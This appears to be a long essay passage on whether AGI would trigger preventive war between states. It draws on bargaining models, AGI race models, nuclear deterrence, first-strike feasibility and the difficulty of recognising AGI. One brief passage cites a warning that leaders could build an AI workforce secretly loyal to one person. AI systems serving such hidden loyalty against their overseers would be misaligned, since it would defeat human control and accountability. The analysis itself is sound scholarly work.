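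AGI fits this account only partly. A secret military project would be a deliberate attempt to shift the balance of power, and the threat of attack might deter it. But companies are building AGI mainly to make money, and largely the same research serves both customers and armed forces. To reassure its rivals, a government would have to hold back one of its most important industries. It may be unwilling to do that even if its rivals can see everything and their threats are serious.

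Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model when a state would attack to stop another from acquiring nuclear weapons. One state works on the weapons while the other gets imperfect information about its progress. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the observer waits and attacks only when success seems imminent, because an earlier war might turn out to be unnecessary. Because its information is imperfect, the observer may miss a programme that is about to succeed, or attack one that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe show in their online appendix that the model predicts no war once the other state has the weapon, because the observer then offers better terms.

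The nuclear record fits the idea that attackers wait, but preventive attacks have been rare even when a programme seemed close to success. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases with intelligence estimates of a programme's progress. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases in which success seemed less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

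Waiting makes less sense if progress is very fast. An observer that planned to act at the last moment would have to recognise that moment, and an intelligence explosion might happen too quickly for that. It would then have to attack early on weak evidence or not at all. Fast progress could also prevent deals. In separate work, Bas and Coe argue that states can agree to stop a nuclear programme only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and that such deals tend to come either early or when the programme seems close to success. The late deals are more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. A country that held out for a late deal over its AGI project could run out of time to negotiate.

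More openness might not help. Delaney thinks that common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but accepts that it could alarm a government that had been calm. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can even encourage nuclear proliferation. According to Chicago Policy Review, this is because a state that sees little progress in another's nuclear programme may relax, which gives the programme a chance to succeed.

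Better information can also make war more likely when the underlying problem is commitment. In Powell's reading of 1939, Britain became readier to fight Germany as it grew more certain that it could never satisfy Hitler, so uncertainty about his aims does not explain its decision to fight. If China became certain that an American AGI project would succeed and that America would use it to dominate, it would have one less reason not to attack.

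### Racing to deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to build AGI. Preemption here means deploying AGI before the other country does, even if it may not be safe. Neither country can attack the other, so the model does not predict war. But it helps explain why a country might not slow down even though its progress frightens everyone, including its own leaders.

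If the AGI is safe, the country that deployed it wins almost everything. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 60, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each country. Deploying first is then worth −30 on average (half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10). Letting the rival deploy is worth −50, because the country faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Each country therefore prefers to deploy, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

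Tan calls the range of situations in which this happens the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe worse does not change the choice, because it lowers the value of both options equally. It also enlarges the region, because deployment then needs a bigger prize to make sense in its own right. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can avoid the disaster, at least while its rival also holds back, so a more terrible war makes both sides more cautious.

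The comparison assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both could wait, each would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan notes that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint could be stable when the danger from AGI outweighed the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his applies once the race is under way. The comparison depends just as much on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser were sure of half the benefits, neither country would gain anything by deploying first.

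In the example above, a country that could also attack would do better by attacking than by deploying or waiting if the attack reliably stopped the rival, the attacker lost less than 30, and it then held back from deploying too. A worse catastrophe would justify an attack with even greater losses. The shared danger therefore affects the decision to use force, even though it cancels out of the decision to deploy first. A government that believed AGI might kill everyone would have a reason to attack even if it did not fear foreign domination.

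### Could AGI make promises easier to believe?

Although AI makes promises hard to believe, Delaney suggests two ways it might also help countries keep them. AI might produce much better lie detectors, so that leaders could prove they meant to honour a treaty. Or developers could build a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. To do this, they could draw on constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow a written set of principles.

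Lie detectors would mainly help with private information. They could show that a president sincerely intended to leave China alone, but not what that president would want after five years of overwhelming power, or what a successor would do. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and still fight, because the rising state may be sincere today and still have good reason to demand more later.

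An AI that refused to take part in domination would deal with the commitment problem more directly, because it would limit what its owner could do. But it would be hard to convince foreign governments, which would have to know that the AI's principles governed its behaviour, that its owner could not retrain it, and that there was no second system without those principles. The Metasophist doubts that anyone could enforce an agreement on weaponised AGI, because other countries can detect a missile test but not the development or testing of an AGI. A public pledge of restraint would add very little without a way to verify it.

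A rising state can also give away some of its new power. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. AGI might be easier to share than land. Its owner could hand over a copy of the model and could not take it back, so the concession would be more believable than a promise about the future. But the rival would also need enough chips to run the model, and the original owner could pull ahead again with the next one. A country that was racing to dominate others would also have to give up that goal in order to share.

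Tan proposes sharing the winnings of the race so that coming second is less frightening. This would help only if the loser could rely on receiving its share. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop sharing, so the agreement would have to give the eventual loser something it could keep, such as control over part of the computing power, before the race ended.

### Governments are not single rational actors

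All of these models treat a state as one person with consistent aims. Fearon says that he is describing an ideal case, and that irrational leaders and domestic politics matter a great deal in practice. Leaders may start a war because they will enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

Powell models how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, a country holds 60% of a disputed prize in peacetime. In a war it would have a 60% chance of winning everything, but the fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, so war would leave the country with 54% on average. If the country acted as a single actor, it would keep the peace. Now suppose the ruling party gets 90% of the country's share if it stays in power and 10% if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50% in peacetime and 90% if it wins a war. Peace is then worth 30% of the prize to the party,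 and war about 44%, so the party chooses war even though the country as a whole loses by it.

AGI could strengthen motives like this if a government expected that losing the race would also make it lose power at home. But domestic politics can also keep a country out of a war that would be rational in theory. Leaders may fear for their own lives, generals may object, and companies with customers and factories in the rival country may lobby against an attack. A government also has only partial control over whether its promises are kept, since private companies are building the AI and the next government may want something different.

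Even when all the conditions for a preventive war are present, war may not follow. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon is cautious about the most famous case, July 1914. The growth of Russian power made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear of decline probably made war more likely in combination with other causes, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that it is rarely enough to cause a war on its own.

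## Would AGI give its owner power that rivals could not resist?

In models of preventive war, a small shift in power rarely justifies fighting. The argument that AGI would start a war assumes an enormous shift, because its first premise is that rivals could not resist whatever the owner of AGI decided to do to them.

### The case for an overwhelming lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the best-known case that AGI would give its owner such power in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* opens with the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, he thinks AI could fit a century of discoveries into a decade, and that a lead of even a few months could be overwhelming.

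One of his illustrations is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs destroyed much of a large Iraqi army in a ground war of about a hundred hours. Much of Iraq's equipment was a generation older. If AI did fit a century of progress into a decade, a two-year lead would equal about twenty years at the old speed, which is roughly the gap between those armies. But a six-month lead would equal only five years, and armies with equipment five years out of date don't usually collapse. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were much faster than a century per decade.

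In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, giving it a decisive strategic advantage. They suggest that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison overstates what better weapons achieved, because the Spanish were also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

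Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more guarded. They identify five national security problems that AGI might create, the first two of which concern the power of states. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. Or it might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for instance by making it easier to find an enemy's forces than to hide one's own. Mitre adds that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first. A wonder weapon would give its owner power that rivals could not resist, but a broad shift would give rivals a chance to adopt the same technology, and might even favour a country that developed AGI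 second.

### What the owner would have to build

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: attacks that nobody can defend against, defences that nobody can get through, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate or "reprogram" rival political systems. In each case somebody has to turn the AI's ideas into something that works in the world, which would take much longer for some of these powers than for others.

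Cyberattack would probably be the first kind of attack an AGI's owner could use it for, because it needs no factories. Mitre asks what the US government would do if a company could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the best 1% of people. Those programmers could immediately start searching a rival's networks for flaws. But the attacker could rehearse only on copies of those networks, and the real ones might have changed or have backups.

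In a chapter for the same volume, James Fearon thinks that a state able to disable its rival's command networks while protecting its own would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work, and he suggests that this might make both slightly less willing to start a war.

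Armies of drones or robots would take longer. An AGI might design a drone swarm quickly, but the state would still need factories, suppliers, trained units and a plan for using them. Fearon points out that this work involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and keep information to themselves. Mueller assumes that armed forces and major economies will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. Fearon guesses that AGI will then help defenders more than attackers, because an invading army has to cross ground where drones can see it.

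Explosive growth would also take years to give one state power over another. Suppose two rivals had economies of the same size, and one began to grow by 30% a year while the other stood still. The first would take just over ten years to become fifteen times as rich as the second, or about four years if its economy doubled every year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists building time among the limits on superintelligence, because moving matter takes time and energy however intelligent the builder is.

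If AGI made its owner's economy fifteen times the size of a rival's, the rival might still be able to resist. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that the American economy is already about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

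Political manipulation needs only computers and an audience, and AI is already good at persuasion. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues. But persuading one person is much easier than making a hostile government give in. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to adopt any opinion its owner liked. He expects it to spread distrust and division instead, which could weaken a rival without giving anyone else control of it. A government that feared such a campaign could also block foreign services, as China already does.

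### Why nuclear weapons limit superiority

An impenetrable defence matters mainly because of nuclear weapons. Until they existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy the cities without winning a battle. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this ability made nuclear weapons revolutionary. He also thinks AGI is unlikely to remove it.

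His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. Because it has them, no country can safely invade it, provided that some would survive a first strike. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop developing its own. A country that AGI had made immensely rich would have the same trouble coercing China or Russia.

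Fearon compares war before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake. The owner of AGI might therefore get its way in minor disputes, but it would struggle to force a nuclear-armed rival to give up anything vital.

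Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a state could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation, or cut the communications between the rival's leaders and their forces.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon's strongest objection is that such a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody could test the whole plan against the real target. As a rough illustration, if a plan had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 95% chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. Real plans include backups, so this calculation understates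 the chance of success. But a single wrong assumption, for instance about where the submarines are, could make many steps fail together.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy explains that the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. He estimates that a single submarine that escaped an attack could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers on land are more vulnerable because AI is good at spotting them in huge collections of images, but their owners could use cheap countermeasures such as netting and decoys. Military analysts expect AI to help forces hide, too. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American armed forces to use AI for deception, among other things.

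A strike could be very effective and still fail. Destroying 95% of a rival's 400 warheads would leave 20. If the attacker's defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 88%. Defences with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would reduce that to 18%, which is still a high risk of losing a city.

In Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of complete success, D is the damage that retaliation would do and I is the cost of attacking. With I set to zero, an attacker with an even chance of success would need a prize as large as the damage it risked, while one with a 95% chance would need a prize worth only about 5% of that damage. A ruthless government that knew it had a 95% chance might therefore be tempted to strike, but no government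 could know this, and much of the deterrent effect comes from that uncertainty.

Tan assumes, in modeling the AGI race, that the loser could not retaliate. On Fearon's account, this assumption is probably wrong, at least if the loser has nuclear weapons.

Missile defence has a similar problem, because it has to stop almost everything while the other side can choose how to get past it. A rival could add decoys, build missiles that change course at random, or deliver its weapons some other way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon also mentions smuggling, and asks why a country that can't keep out drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices.

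Cutting communications may be the most plausible of the three, according to the summary of the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. A bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from attack, but the networks connecting it to the missiles are not. Fearon replies that this damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it by bombing or by overthrowing the government. He also thinks states can isolate these networks from the outside world much more thoroughly. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that nuclear warheads are a primitive technology and that missiles can run on 1950s engineering, which leaves an AI less to interfere with.

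### What no intelligence could work out

Arguments about AGI and nuclear weapons can go on indefinitely, because somebody can always imagine an AGI that defeats the latest countermeasure. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He tries to settle these arguments by looking for things that no intelligence could do. For example, no AGI could predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in a private room, because it would not have the information. It also could not reliably forecast whether a war would turn nuclear, because that depends on too many events that nobody can observe.

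An attacker planning a first strike has to combine faint and conflicting signals from many sensors into one picture of where its targets are. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, makes the stronger claim that this task may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. The claim rests on results in theoretical computer science. The computing needed to solve an intractable problem grows so fast with the problem's size that a better computer barely helps.

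A defender can make real targets harder to identify by adding decoys. If each object that the sensors detect could be real or fake, 20 objects allow about a million combinations (2²⁰) and 100 allow more than a million trillion trillion (2¹⁰⁰). *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and Alvin Moon, takes the same approach to AGI in general and discusses limits set by computational complexity and the laws of physics.

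These limits are real, but an attacker may not need to solve the hardest version of the problem. A sensor that could tell a real launcher from a fake one would make the number of combinations irrelevant. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people who expect complexity to keep AI weak rely on many questionable premises and overlook how valuable a small advantage in intelligence can be. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an AI used for hacking probably could not break a hard mathematical limit, but might find an unexpected way around the assumptions people made when they relied on that limit. For example, an AI that couldn't break a code might still find an officer who had written down the password.

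Superintelligence might also do something nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues say that people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about superintelligence, including Fearon's, which he means to cover both AGI and superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that AGI at roughly human level would give its owner power that rivals could not resist.

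### How AI could still weaken deterrence

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear deterrence has lasted because defeating it, though physically possible, would cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, and the rival had no comparable AI, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The country leading in AI could then afford sensors and defences on a scale no country has attempted.

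The tenfold saving is the weakest part of this case. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of that work free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall to between a third and a half. For costs to fall to a tenth, production and components would also have to become far cheaper. Pimpale argues that they would, because the price of a specialised component is mostly engineering and testing. That may be true of a satellite's instruments, but it is harder to believe of fuel, launch sites and assembly.

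A longer essay by the same author, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country could become able to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The estimate assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace into the 2030s, that both superpowers use it throughout their defence industries, and that one of them is well ahead. The most feasible way to disarm a rival would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of its weapons are at known bases. Pimpale calls the analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret, and accepts that research would at some point have to wait for physical experiments, however capable the AI became.

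A rival would probably notice a building programme on that scale. Winter-Levy thinks software could be more dangerous in this respect, because a state might suddenly get much better at analysing intelligence it already collects without outsiders knowing. He sees the critical question as whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a nuclear force could at times be more vulnerable than before, until its owner fixed the problem.

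A state with this capability might not use it. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would be confident enough to attack. The United States never used its early monopoly on atomic bombs to attack the Soviet Union. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

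Threatened states might also protect themselves from attack in ways that endangered everyone. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but they expect countries to take drastic steps if it seemed about to. A government could let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody regularly tells it not to. A weak state might even threaten to blow up its whole nuclear stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Such measures could preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, so AGI could increase the danger of war even if it never gave its owner irresistible power.

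Fearon's argument is more convincing than Pimpale's because it assumes only that the attacker could never be sure enough of success, while Pimpale's scenario requires a large and lasting lead, a collapse in costs, slow countermeasures and a government willing to gamble. The main exception would be a superintelligence that improved so fast that rivals had no time to respond.

### Who would the owner be?

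On the present path, the first owner of AGI would be a company. A company has no army and could not build a national missile defence. It could use AGI for hacking or persuasion, which need little except computers. But most of the powers on Mueller's list would require a government to take control of the AGI or persuade the company to cooperate.

Mueller notes that China's leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use an AGI built by an American company. The US government has some legal power to compel such a company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can order companies to put defence contracts first. But in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Even a lawful seizure might not work well. Soldiers could occupy the data centres in a day, but the government would still need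 the engineers who knew how to run and improve the models, and some of them might resign.

Aschenbrenner proposed that the US government take over the leading AI companies. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach observes that the proposal depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays under control. Commercial deals and looser export controls have since gone against the tighter security Aschenbrenner expected. The Chinese government may find a takeover easier because, according to Mueller, China's AI industry is more centrally controlled.

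Other states have more to fear from some kinds of owner than from others. A company that sells access to its AGI spreads some of the benefits abroad and may have foreign governments as customers, which is more reassuring to other states than a company that keeps its best system to itself. An AGI that belonged to the armed forces would look much more like a weapon, but other states could then negotiate with a government over its use. If a company ran the AGI and the armed forces paid for it, the government would get access sooner than by seizing it, though the company might refuse some kinds of work.

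The real owner could also be a few people. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that company bosses, heads of state or military officials could build an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. A foreign government would then be wrong to treat "the United States" or "China" as the owner, and would have little reason to rely on the official government's promises.

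### How long would the lead last?

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that a country would need two to five years to turn a lead into the ability to disarm its rivals. If both countries kept improving at the same rate, China would match the AI that the United States had at the start of its build-up before even the fastest build-up was a third complete, so the American lead would have to grow for the build-up to succeed.

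A country's lead in AI might grow, since the country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. Pimpale also suspects that the leading companies are so close together largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. A government that treated AI as a matter of national security could stop that.

Theft, however, could narrow a state's lead in AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a huge lead is unlikely if nobody can stop a powerful state from stealing AI models, because competitors can catch up by stealing the latest model, as long as they know how to use and improve it. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He was arguing for much better security, but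 his forecast also suggests that the decisive lead he describes would be hard to keep.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that gradual progress would be decisive. People who want to race seem to assume that an AI at some level could dominate AIs only one level below it. If it couldn't, the leader would have to get several levels ahead and stay there.

Mueller suggests that China could choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first while it spied on them and prepared to put the technology to better use. This has happened before with weapons. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany used tanks far more effectively in 1940. China could also stay safe from attack without matching American AI, by keeping enough of its nuclear weapons hidden or protected, which is much easier than finding and destroying another country's.

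### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. For most of the others, the claim that rivals could not resist AGI's owner is much closer to the truth, and the "subnuclear dominance" that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes would be enough to leave them unable to resist. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example fits these states well, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for it.

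Fearon accepts that the first armed forces to make good use of AGI might seize territory from such countries, as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he thinks this would be nothing very new in the history of military technology. Goldstein and Salib expect larger effects. They argue that a superpower with AGI could start and win many proxy wars, because no government would risk its own cities over such wars and nuclear threats would therefore not be believable. They also argue that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For instance, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

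Countries such as Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. That promise would be harder to believe if China became far stronger in conventional war, because the United States might then have to choose between abandoning an ally and using nuclear weapons first. Taiwan has no formal promise of defence.

The states with the most to fear from another country's AGI are therefore the least able to stop it by force. A country without nuclear weapons that attacked an American or Chinese AI project would probably be defeated. If AGI led to a war involving such a country, the AGI's owner would probably be the attacker. Some governments might decide they needed their own nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks AGI could make easier to get.

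Superior technology may not bring political control, even over a country without nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had a clear technological advantage in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars after years of trying to impose its political preferences.

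## Would states recognise AGI in time to fight over it?

The second premise of the argument is that rivals would recognise AGI, or its approach, while they could still do something about it, since a government can't fight to stop something it hasn't noticed. The atomic bomb met this condition. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris within a week, and President Truman announced the test the following month. AGI may never produce an event as easy to detect as a nuclear test.

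### Why AGI may have no date

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

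Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, on whose test Astra had earned its most striking score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, according to Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"). That same week, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives thought they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have it internally by year's end. Even an accurate intelligence report of these statements would not have helped a foreign government much in judging whether AGI had arrived.

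The companies partly mean different things by AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, lists four incompatible definitions. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, Anthropic by speeding up research, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, by how efficiently a system learns. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once tied some of its terms to the arrival of AGI, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with fixed dates. Rival governments would struggle to use AGI as a red line if two business partners with billions of dollars at stake gave up on the term.

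Abilities also arrive unevenly. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on a test of automating office work, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On ARC Prize's test, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Negele, Juijn and colleagues write in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that this "jagged frontier" and industry hype make it hard for occasional observers to judge what AI can do.

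The most capable models may not be public. Within days of launching Astra, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof and Astra helped verify it. Other governments could learn this from the news because OpenAI chose to publish, but a company that wanted to hide its progress could have kept the proof secret. An intelligence explosion might also happen in existing data centres, which look much the same from a satellite whether their chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

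Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are more optimistic. They expect commercial competition to keep breakthroughs fairly public, because companies want customers and investors to know about them. That is a good reason to expect companies to publicise their products, but it applies less to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that a state could hide military uses of AI behind visible commercial ones.

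Some people doubt that there will be any threshold for states to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts, so a company's announcement of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. Wu reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people may not find a turning point even afterwards.

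### If human-level AI is already here

AGI may already have arrived without most governments noticing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023) that the leading models of the time were AGI, and predicted that people would recognise this decades later. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about more recent models.

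According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they define general intelligence as competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no human being would pass. They also don't require a body, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

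- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They argue that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof that came seven months later was arguably an example of the third tier, although Astra itself didn't find it.

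Other researchers use different criteria for AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, as saying that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Both describe real differences between AI and people, but it is hard to see why either difference would stop an AI from being militarily important. Poor reliability is a better reason to doubt that present systems would alarm a rival's generals.

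If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI existed by February 2026 at the latest, and states fought no war over it in the next ten months. On their definition, the claim that AGI by itself would start a war between states has already failed.

Unless the claim that AGI by itself starts a war comes with a time limit, no amount of peace can count against it, because a defender can always reply that the war is merely late. Defenders who reply instead that governments haven't recognised AGI for what it is may be right, but they concede that AGI does not start a war by itself, because somebody also has to recognise it.

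This test does not rule out weaker versions of the claim. If AGI created a 10% chance of war each year, the first year would still be peaceful nine times out of ten. A few months without war are strong evidence that AGI does not make war certain and quick, but very weak evidence about whether it raises the risk.

### Moving the trigger

The best reply is that a rival would attack over an intelligence explosion, or over a military lead that the owner could use, but not over human-level AI alone. This fits the strongest versions of the argument, which are mostly about superintelligence, and it explains why nobody went to war over Astra.

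It also changes the claim from "AGI would start a war" to "AGI would start a war if it led quickly to something much more powerful", and that extra step might take years or never happen. If someone defending the claim picks a later trigger each time a new model appears without a war, the claim will again be impossible to test.

Naming the trigger in advance would solve this last problem. Toner recommends this in *The term AGI is almost useless* for any prediction that AI will suddenly change the world. One milestone she suggests is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. A claim that war would follow within, say, two years of that milestone could be proved false.

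The two proposed triggers would give rivals different amounts of warning. AI research could become fully automated inside one company without any outward sign. A usable military lead would be easier to see, at least if it depended on fleets of drones, new sensors or missile defences. But by the time those were in service, a rival's attack might come too late.

### Why beliefs matter more than facts

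Mueller avoids much of this difficulty by separating what AGI can do from what leaders expect of it. A government decides whether to attack based on its estimate of a rival's progress, which may be too high or too low.

Suppose China's leaders became convinced that an American AI would be able to find all their missile submarines within a year. They might attack even if Fearon is right that no AI could do this reliably. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. Now suppose the AI really is about to be able to find the submarines, but China's leaders think the idea is science fiction. They would have no reason to start a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to react this way, because they have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence of it. The same complacency would make them slow to notice other dangers from AI.

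Leaders' expectations of AGI depend partly on people who gain from raising them. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while the country is ahead and its rival is nervous. He admits that the government has fairly little influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to make large promises to investors. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Anyone who tells governments that AGI will bring total dominance may be making the predicted war more likely.

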